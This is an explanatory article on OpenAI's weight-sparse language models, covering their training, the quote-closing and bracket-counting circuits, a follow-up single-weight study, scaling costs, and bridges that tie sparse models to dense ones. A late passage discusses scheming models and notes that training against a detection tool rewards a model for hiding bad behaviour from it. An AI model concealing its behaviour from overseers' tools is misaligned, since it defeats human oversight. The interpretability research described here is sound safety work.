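# OpenAI's weight-sparse language models: hopes of scaling them, bridges to dense models, and criticisms

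## The November 2025 result: language models with almost all weights set to zero

A weight-sparse language model is a neural network trained so that most of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, are exactly zero. In November 2025, six OpenAI researchers published a group of small models of this kind, the sparsest with about one nonzero weight in a thousand. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), describes how they trained the models and traced a few simple behaviours through them connection by connection, which is close to impossible in an ordinary language model. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

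### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that these probabilities fit a large body of text better. The average error that remains is the pretraining loss, which serves here as the measure of a model's ability, with a lower loss meaning a more capable model.

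Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each entry in that list is a residual channel. The model has a series of layers, and each layer holds two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which read from the stream and add their results back to it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of one layer, which in simplified notation is:

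h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Since every block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of everything written to it up to that point, and a researcher can examine what each block contributed.

An MLP consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. MLPs work on one token at a time, while attention blocks move information between tokens, using many heads in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. These are short lists of numbers, whose entries are called attention channels. The head compares the query with all the keys and gives each token a share, larger for better matches, so that the shares add up to one.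 It then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all weights are nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many different things at once, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activation. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but warned that it was unclear how far the finding would apply to real ones.

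The standard remedy has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active "features" drawn from a very large dictionary. Many of these features are easier to understand than neurons, but the connections between them can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even with a perfect dictionary, the features would have to pass through a residual stream with too few channels for each to have its own, so two features that never interact in practice can appear strongly connected. Gao and colleagues similarly worried that circuits found using a learned dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary, so they changed how the model itself is trained.

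It is still unclear whether superposition is why dense models are hard to read. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that had convinced much of the field. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found similar evidence in an ordinary language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where most neurons have either a single function or one that far outweighs the rest. OpenAI's measurements do not depend on the answer, because they compare the sizes of circuits and assume nothing about why dense circuits are large. The case that sparse training is worth the effort is more vulnerable, because it rests partly on dense models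 being hard to read.

### Training under a limit on connections

Gao and colleagues used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with minor modifications. Most of their models had eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context length of 256 tokens. The training text was about 35 billion tokens of Python code written by two OpenAI base models from the GPT-4 family. About 10 billion of those tokens were deliberately simple, repetitive code, which the researchers hoped would make interesting circuits show up in small models.

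After each step of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, the training program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The rule also applies to the biases and the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token. The program still computes an update for a zeroed weight at the next step, and the weight returns if it grows large enough to displace another. Training therefore selects the connections and learns their strengths at the same time.

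Gao and colleagues began with a dense model and steadily tightened the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). They found that this helped optimisation substantially. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for most neurons and attention channels to reduce the number of "dead" neurons, which never activate, although this lowered accuracy somewhat.

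A second, milder constraint applies to activations. At each point where a block reads, computes or writes, only the largest quarter of the values pass through, and the rest become zero. A zero weight removes a connection for every input, whereas the set of zero activations changes from token to token. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but too much made it worse again.

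Sparse weights should intuitively make a model easier to understand. A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few residual channels. Spreading a concept over many channels, or over more neurons than it needs, takes up connections that the model could use elsewhere, so training favours representing each concept with its own small set of neurons and channels. OpenAI deliberately kept one component dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens commonly follow which.

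### Measuring interpretability by circuit size

There is no direct way to measure how understandable a network is, so Gao and colleagues used a stand-in: the size of the smallest circuit that can perform a given task. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight that connects two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than those in some earlier work on circuits, which treated an entire attention head as a single node and so left whatever happens inside the head unexplained.

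The researchers wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task requires it to close an unfinished string with a single or a double quote. Another requires it to follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string. Others require the model to distinguish a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or a dictionary from a list.

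For each task they then pruned the model, that is, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the job with everything else switched off. The procedure attaches a switch to every node, controlled by an adjustable number τ:

x → x · σ(τ), where σ(τ) is 1 if τ is above zero and 0 if it is below

Switching off a node freezes it at its average activation over the training text rather than at zero, a technique called mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input but still supplies the rest of the network with a typical value. Each switch has the same setting for every example and every token, so a single circuit has to serve the whole task. An optimiser adjusts all the values of τ together to minimise the task error plus a penalty for each node kept. A step function gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the researchers substituted a smooth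 curve when calculating the adjustments. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the task loss just meets a target of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. A model's score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in the resulting circuits.

The main result compares a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply by computing less. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, and this advantage was about the same at whatever level of task performance Gao and colleagues required of the circuit.

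A small circuit that suffices for a task could still be one of several redundant circuits, and perhaps not the one the full model relies on. So Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, freezing the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed. Both tests use mean ablation, which they call an imperfect measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit matches what the full model computes.

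### The circuit that closes a quotation

To check whether small circuits were also understandable, the researchers worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The clearest of the three closes strings. Suppose the text so far is `print("Circuit sparsity` and the model must now choose between `")` and `')`. The correct choice depends on whether the opening token was `("` or `('`, and that token may be far back in the text.

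The computation runs as follows, combining the account of Gao and colleagues with the plainer one from OpenAI.

1. The embedding of the opening token marks a single quote in one residual channel and a double quote in another.
2. In the first layer, two MLP neurons combine these signals and write to two further channels. Channel 985 acts as a quote detector, positive for either kind of opening quote. Channel 460 acts as a quote type classifier, positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
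3. In a later layer (number 10), one attention head takes its key from the quote detector and its value from the quote type classifier. The query at the final token is a positive constant, whatever the text says. Query and key therefore match strongly only at the opening quote, and the head passes over the tokens in between and copies the classifier's value to the final token.
4. The copied value arrives in channel 83 of the final token. A positive value makes `")` more likely and a negative value makes `')` more likely.

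The entire mechanism uses five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key pair and one value channel. Each read from a channel and each write to one counts as a separate node, as do a query and its key, so there are 12 nodes in total, connected by 9 edges.

The claim that the query is constant is a simplification, which the researchers tested by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. They also found that in ordinary code outside the task, the signal that the attention head writes to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, so it means the same thing there as in the task. But Gao and colleagues picked that node as a good example, and they say that not all the nodes in the circuit have a single meaning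 across the training text.

The four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these. Someone who came across one of these components without knowing about the quote task would therefore have only a few dozen connections to examine. The researchers are optimistic that they could have understood this circuit by reading the weights, without any task-specific data.

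### Counting brackets and tracking variables

The second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with `]` or, if the list sits inside another list, with `]]`. The token `[` activates a detector. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it attends about equally to all the text so far and averages the detector's output over it. The head writes this average to a residual channel as a measure of nesting depth. A second head, in layer 4, produces a signal for `]]` only when the depth passes a threshold.

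The model judges nesting depth by averaging over tokens, which let the researchers predict how to fool it. If the detector has the value 1 at each open bracket, two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one bracket gives 0.1. In a nested list of forty tokens, the average drops to 0.05, lower than that of the short flat list. The full, unpruned model did wrongly close long nested lists with `]`, and its errors followed the decline in the depth channel. An unmatched bracket in a comment above a flat list caused the opposite error, a false `]]`.

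This is arguably the paper's best evidence that the explanations are more than plausible stories, because it revealed errors that nobody had looked for. Gao and colleagues also found that dense models of similar ability fail on long lists too. The shared failure is consistent with dense models also counting brackets by averaging, but does not prove it, because a different mechanism could also weaken with length.

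The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the quote circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description above also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which add another 1,217 edges. To get the simple version, the researchers removed parts they judged redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition if used carelessly. They doubt anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

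The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues present this as only a partial explanation.

### How much of the models remains unexplained

The evidence indicates that simple behaviours in these models have compact circuits, which are sufficient and necessary under mean ablation, and that a person can follow at least the simplest of them from start to finish. Each circuit also holds for a whole task rather than just one prompt, as the team stresses in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. But the three worked examples were the ones that looked simplest, and all 20 tasks are two-way choices in Python. On harder tasks,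 concepts are still spread over several nodes that also serve other functions. Some nodes carry information in the strength of their activation, so explaining when they switch on is not enough. The models are also small and take far more compute to train than dense models of the same ability, which is one reason the paper also tests "bridges" to existing dense models.

Most of the computation in each model lies outside the circuits that the researchers examined, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of it remain uninterpreted. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) give some idea of the proportion. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of one of OpenAI's sparse models, without choosing a task first. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed most,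 and had a language model propose short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then tested the best rule on new text. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text.

About 15% of the nonzero MLP weights in OpenAI's model had a short rule that held up reliably, rising to roughly a quarter among the weights with the largest effect on predictions. In a matched pair of small models trained on children's-style stories, 9.6% of the sparse model's weights had one, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. Sparse training seems to make individual connections easier to understand, not only the circuits for tasks chosen in advance. Some of the remaining 85% of weights in OpenAI's model may do something orderly that one short rule cannot capture, and many have so little effect on predictions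 that any rule for them is hard to test.

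## The hope of a fully interpretable GPT-3, its cost, and the doubts

In November 2025 OpenAI's researchers could explain only a small part of their own sparse models. They hoped to build a much larger one that would be fully interpretable and about as capable as GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 was by then well behind frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Gao and colleagues wrote that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and that fully interpreting a frontier model with their method will be infeasible.

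### What an interpretable GPT-3 would be for

The paper proposes a series of "interpretable model organisms up to the capability level of GPT-3". Biologists study model organisms, such as the fruit fly, because they are convenient and much of what researchers learn from them applies to other species. The researchers hope the same will be true of circuit motifs, small arrangements of connections that networks use repeatedly. The quote-closing circuit might contain one, an attention head that finds a marked token and copies a value from it. If sparse and dense transformers of all sizes learn the same motifs, researchers could catalogue them in a readable model and then know what to look for in an unreadable one. Gao and colleagues write in their forum post that this is their main theory of how the work could matter, and that a fully interpreted model at GPT-3's level could greatly help in developing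 a general theory of cognition.

The evidence for shared motifs is thin so far. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same tokens. The correlation between their per-token losses was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can have high loss on the same token and still compute their answers differently.

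Gao said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new LLM exposes the secrets of how AI really works* (2025) that a fully interpretable GPT-3, with every part understandable to people, might come "within a few years". OpenAI was more guarded in its own summary, calling the project a very ambitious bet and offering no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

In a personal essay from December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao set the nearer goal of an interpretable GPT-1, the much smaller model that began OpenAI's series in 2018. Gao thought researchers could build it by designing better measures of interpretability and then improving their models on those measures, and that studying the result would teach them how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao didn't withdraw the GPT-3 target in the essay, but put at least these two steps before it.

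Gao is also not especially attached to training models to be interpretable. A short post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to pretrain new models as a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. Gao wants circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most others. Setting weights to zero is a simple way to guarantee this, though at "a terrible cost".

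### What happens as the models grow

The main evidence that the method could scale comes from comparing models on pretraining loss and circuit size. The models that no other model beats on both measures form what Gao and colleagues call the capability-interpretability frontier. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed shrinks the circuits but raises the loss, so the model only moves along the frontier. Widening the model without adding layers improves the frontier itself. When the researchers did this with the number of nonzero weights fixed, both the loss and the circuits shrank.

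A wider model can represent anything that a narrower one can, simply by leaving its extra neurons unused, and it has more freedom in where to place each connection. Gao and colleagues estimate the information needed to specify which weights are nonzero as roughly

K · log N

where K is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number. The same K connections also spread over more neurons and channels, so each has fewer of them to trace. Because the formula is logarithmic in N, each doubling of the total adds only the same fixed amount of freedom, which suggests that widening alone may bring diminishing returns.

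Less encouragingly, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not improve the frontier. This matters for the GPT-3 target because much of large language models' ability comes from the amount of text they train on.

The researchers tried a second measure of interpretability. They replaced the activation of each node in a circuit with one of two values, on or off, and checked how well the circuit still did its task. Wider models tended to do better on this measure, although the results were noisy. Models with more nonzero weights also tended to do better, whereas circuit size would suggest that they are less interpretable. Which of two models is more interpretable can therefore depend on the measure, which makes it harder to say what a scaled-up model should be optimised for.

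Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge". GPT-1 had a little over 100 million weights, nearly all of them nonzero. A sparse model may need a different number of nonzero weights to match GPT-1's ability, so the comparison is loose, but it helps explain why GPT-1 is a nearer goal than GPT-3.

### Why sparse models cost so much

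Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If the same ratio held at that size, which nobody has tested, training a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, in the range of the largest training runs of 2023 to 2025.

Much of the penalty comes from the design of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. On Nvidia's H100, specialised units called Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in half-precision matrix multiplication, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Tensor Cores are fast because they work on solid rectangular blocks of a matrix, which the chip copies into fast memory in bulk and reuses many times. Weight-sparse training leaves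 the nonzero weights scattered anywhere in the matrix, so nearly every block contains a few nonzero weights and many zeros, and the chip moves and multiplies them all.

The chip's general-purpose units, CUDA cores, can skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower. On these figures alone, they should be faster once fewer than about one weight in 16 is nonzero, but in practice Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Their sparsest models, with one nonzero weight in a thousand, are well below that threshold. The team also tried a compromise that Tensor Cores support, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this can at most double the speed.

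Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. Choosing which zeroed weights to restore requires calculating how useful every possible connection would be. This is done by multiplying two dense matrices, and removing more weights does not reduce the computation. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeroed ones, and training went worse when the researchers kept only the most important averages. Finally, each model starts dense and becomes sparse gradually, so much of its training happens before it is fully sparse.

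Some of the inefficiency arose because Gao and colleagues wrote faster routines but did not use them in training, since the necessary software changes would have slowed down experiments. The team considers the remaining engineering problems tractable, but concludes that weight-sparse models of this kind cannot match dense ones in efficiency, even on custom hardware. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

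OpenAI sees two ways around the problem. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, which is the purpose of bridges. The other is to find more efficient ways of training for interpretability. Gao's posts mention the Jacobian sparse autoencoder as a candidate that would not require a new language model. It trains the features of an auxiliary network so that each depends on only a few others.

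### Whether the method can handle harder behaviour

Even with unlimited compute, the circuits might become too complicated to follow. Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College, told MIT Technology Review that she doubted the technique would scale to larger models that must handle a variety of harder tasks. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, was more favourable and thought the work had the right goal.

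Gao and colleagues concede much of Grigsby's point. Because their nodes are so small, they expect "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviours in more capable models, even on optimistic assumptions. The bracket circuit is already far more entangled with the rest of its network than the quote circuit. They propose to handle this complexity with automated interpretability, which they suspect lacks good basic units; they think sparse circuits could supply them. They also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, which would limit every attempt at full reverse engineering, including those that start from dense models.

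A related doubt is whether the method can explain the behaviour that matters most for safety. Researchers would most like to find the circuits behind a model's goals, or behind the principles it follows when nobody is checking, but these are much harder to test than the closing of a quotation. A quotation has one correct ending, and it is not obvious which two-way choice would isolate a hidden goal. Gao and colleagues mention deception, refusal and goal-seeking as possible subjects, but for a narrower project that would train a bridged sparse model only on text relevant to one of them. Nobody appears to have shown that a weight-sparse model contains a readable circuit for any of the three.

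### Testing the model one weight at a time

The July 2026 study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim comes closest to testing whether people could understand every part of a sparse model. It found that about 15% of the nonzero MLP weights in OpenAI's model have a reliable short rule, but this figure depends heavily on how the pair generated and scored the rules.

The language model that proposed the rules, Gemini 3 Flash, worked from the passages that accounted for 90% of a weight's effect on predictions, and wrote 100 candidates per weight as short Python functions. To score a rule, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

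recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_intact) / (L_removed − L_intact)

Here L_intact is the loss of the unmodified model, L_removed is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. They repeated the calculation with the weight active only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. The rule's score was the lower of recovery and one minus the inverse, and it had to reach 0.75.

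Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is only 0.0002 when the weight stays active where the rule applies, recovery is 0.8. If the increase is 0.0009 when the weight stays active only where the rule doesn't apply, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, and the rule passes. A rule that picked half the text at random would score about 0.5.

With 100 candidate rules per weight, some will fit one piece of text by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the winning rule on new text, then on ten more samples, where its average score had to be reliably above the threshold.

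| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Small sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Small dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative gap between sparse and dense models grew as the test became stricter. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m, where the choice of text accounted for the rest. The percentages themselves are less certain than the ranking, because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, with stronger models finding more. The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which does not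 match the reliable rates in its table.

Most of the rules match a single token, such as a digit or the word `import`, and cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Single-token rules also do poorly on one weight in the quote circuit, which affects predictions inside an open string. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, but allowing rules to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

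A passing rule also falls far short of a full explanation, because it predicts when a weight matters but not what the weight contributes. The sample covered only MLP weights, so the percentages do not describe attention, which performs much of the computation in all three of OpenAI's worked examples.

Examining single weights also revealed more detail than examining neurons. One neuron in the small sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speaking, judging by its activations. That label is fair, but it leaves out most of what the neuron's connections do. The neuron has 86 incoming weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Some respond to "said" or "whispered", some lower the neuron's activation after "thought" or "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The effects of the remaining 66 weights were too small to measure.

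### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

Better tools may well raise the 15%. But if a model had ten million nonzero weights and a rule for each, somebody would still have to make sense of ten million rules together. One commenter on Gao's December essay argued that full human understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it.

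The commenter then considered two weaker goals. The first is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. The commenter objected that being certain of an answer would still require understanding the whole network, because hidden structure elsewhere could overturn it. The second is to accept good but imperfect arguments. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this goal, but pointed out that networks often compensate when a researcher removes a component, and that some attention heads work against the behaviour under study. The commenter also saw little reason to call the project ambitious if imperfect arguments are enough.

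The word "ambitious" refers to a wider dispute. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had turned towards what they call pragmatic interpretability, which puts immediate usefulness ahead of complete understanding. Gao's essay defends the older aim, and compares the two approaches to adding print statements to a faulty program and running it in a debugger. Print statements give a programmer a few clues at a time, which can mislead, while a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects the difference to matter most when a model's behaviour cannot settle a question such as whether it is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on very different future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if we know why it works.

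Gao does not define full understanding precisely, and argues that the field can measure progress without a precise definition. But he admits that every existing technique, including OpenAI's own, scores zero on the strictest measures available. Gao says this leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it also means that no technique has yet shown progress on the measures that would matter most.

Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that if developers use a pragmatic tool to detect bad behaviour and then train against what it finds, they also reward the model for hiding that behaviour from the tool. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause of the bad behaviour. The commenter would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

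The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. The commenter who thought full understanding impossible still wanted ambitious work to continue, because they thought it more likely to carry over to future systems. The two sides still disagree mostly about how much effort the work deserves and whether it can produce results in time. The single-weight study gives the optimists some support here, since a language model wrote all of its explanations.

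### OpenAI's plans by December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger weight-sparse model by early December 2026, or to have announced a change of plan. But it has shown interest in Goodfire, a company that takes a different approach. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times, as OpenAI staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that the neurons of ordinary networks are already legible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names Goodfire as one of four outside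 assessors of its models' alignment and safeguards.

If Cammarata is right, there is much less reason to pay 100 times as much for a sparse model. Other researchers were sceptical in reactions that MIT Technology Review gathered in October 2026 and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

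## Bridges: tying a sparse model to an existing dense model

Nearly all the language models people use are dense, so an explanation of a sparse model matters much more if it also holds for dense ones. The quote-closing circuit shows how one sparse model closes quotations, but a dense model equally good at this might use the same mechanism or a quite different one.

Gao and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by training a sparse model to follow a particular dense model step by step. They connected the two with "bridges", trained maps that translate each model's internal state into the other's. If the translation is good enough, a researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model and use it to explain the dense one. Each dense model would still need its own sparse model, and sparse training takes a lot of compute.

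### How a bridge connects the two models

Training changes the sparse model and the bridges but not the dense model. A bridge sits before every attention block and every MLP block, so a four-layer model has eight. Each bridge consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and keeps only the values largest in magnitude, to predict the sparse model's stream at the same point. The decoder is just a matrix that predicts the dense stream from the sparse one. The two streams can have different widths.

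Gao and colleagues note that a bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the features there produce the features at the next point. With a bridge, the sparse model's weights supply those connections, and they are few enough to trace.

### What the training enforces

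The sparse model learns to predict text in the usual way, and three further losses tie it to the dense model. In simplified notation, dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse residual streams just before block i, fᵢ and gᵢ are the encoder and decoder at that point, and y is the dense model's prediction of the next token.

One loss makes the activations match:

L_match = Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

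NMSE is the normalised mean squared error, the average squared gap between two lists of numbers relative to the size of the numbers. The formula penalises the encoder's errors in predicting the sparse stream and the decoder's errors in predicting the dense stream, summed over all the bridges.

A close match can still miss something important. Suppose the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation in its stream. A decoder could leave that direction out entirely and still have an error of only about 0.01. The other two losses therefore look at predictions, using hybrid passes in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it:

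L_dense→sparse = Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

L_sparse→dense = Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Sᵢ is the sparse model from block i to the output, and Dᵢ is the same part of the dense model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero only when they are identical. In a dense-to-sparse pass, the dense model runs as far as block i, the encoder translates its stream, and the sparse model completes the prediction. The sparse model's later blocks must therefore be able to use what the dense model's earlier blocks produce. In a sparse-to-dense pass, the sparse model's earlier blocks must supply everything the dense model's later blocks require, in a form they can use.

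Gao and colleagues train only on passes that switch once between sparse and dense blocks. In a four-layer model, which has eight blocks, the switch can happen at any of eight points and in either direction, making 16 passes. Ideally, they would train on every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. L blocks allow 2ᴸ mixtures, so the four-layer model has 256. An eight-layer model would have 32 single-switch passes and 65,536 mixtures.

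If the bridges translated perfectly, all the other mixtures would work too, since each model could continue the computation from wherever the other stopped. But real bridges make errors, and each extra switch can add more. The most direct test of a sparse block would be to run the dense model with that block in place of its dense counterpart. Training did not include this mixture, which needs two switches, one into the sparse model and one back out. Gao and colleagues give no results for such mixtures.

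### Turning a sparse edit into a dense edit

To test a bridge, the researchers change one channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. They begin with a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a string opens with a double or a single quote. At each token they subtract the channel's activation on the actual prompt from its activation on the alternative prompt. They then multiply the difference by the channel's row in the bridge, a list of numbers that gives the effect of that channel on every channel of the dense stream:

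change to dense stream = strength × activation difference × bridge row

The strength runs from 0, for no edit, to 1, for the full difference. In an invented example where the dense stream has three channels, the activation difference is −5, the strength is 0.5 and the bridge row is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), the edit adds (−0.5, 0.25, −1.0) to the dense stream at that token. The dense model then completes its prediction without further input from the sparse model.

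Bridges translate the raw residual streams, which can differ greatly in scale between the two models, but the nodes in a circuit read the stream after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard size. Gao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the bridge's weights by the ratio of the two streams' typical sizes.

Because the bridge row is the same for every token, each edit pushes the dense stream along one fixed direction by an amount that varies by token. This is a form of steering, a common technique for changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Here, the sparse model provides the direction and the size of the push at each token.

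### The two experiments

Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, each with a different four-layer sparse model bridged to it. For each task, the researchers pruned the sparse model to find a small circuit. They then hand-picked a node that seemed important to the task and appeared to represent something recognisable.

In the experiment on closing strings, the sparse model's circuit resembled the quote-closing circuit described earlier. The chosen channel, at the input to the last attention block, recorded the type of quote. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a double-quoted string and pushed its activations towards those for a single-quoted one, and the probability that the model would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

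The other task was to follow `while True` with a colon but `return True` with a new line. The chosen channel, at the input to the last MLP block, was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and pushed its activations towards those for `while True`. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. They describe this as consistent with "partially editing" the dense model's representation of how the line should end. The dense model may also carry that information in directions the chosen channel's row does not cover.

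### What successful steering can establish

The experiments show that a bridge can turn a recognisable channel in a sparse model into a direction that affects the dense model's output in the expected way. This is informative because the bridges and the sparse model could have matched the dense model overall without giving any single channel a clear meaning there. But the experiments cover only two hand-picked channels on two simple tasks, and Gao and colleagues don't say how often a channel chosen at random, or by a fixed rule, would work as well.

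The experiments also don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. The sparse-to-dense loss already trains the sparse model to produce activations that, once decoded, work in the dense model's later blocks. If the sparse model stores the quote type mainly in one channel, the decoder has to convert that channel into a form the dense model can use as a quote type. Steering confirms that the decoder does this, but the dense model's earlier blocks could still have computed the quote type with an entirely different circuit.

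Steering directions can transfer even between models that were not trained to match. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) used a linear map in 20 pairs of language models to translate the internal states of a "teacher", such as Llama 3 8B, into those of a smaller "student", often from a different family. Interventions based on the translated states were effective in every pair. Their success was almost unrelated to the map's overall accuracy (correlation −0.071), which suggests that a low matching error is a poor guide to how well edits will transfer across a bridge. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, for a similar map between models, transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, "not whether the two representations are identical".

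Gao and colleagues also describe no comparison with a simple baseline: a steering direction found using only the dense model. One could compute such a direction by taking the difference between the dense model's average activations on double-quoted and single-quoted strings. If it steered equally well, the bridge would have added nothing to the steering, although the sparse circuit might still help explain where the direction comes from.

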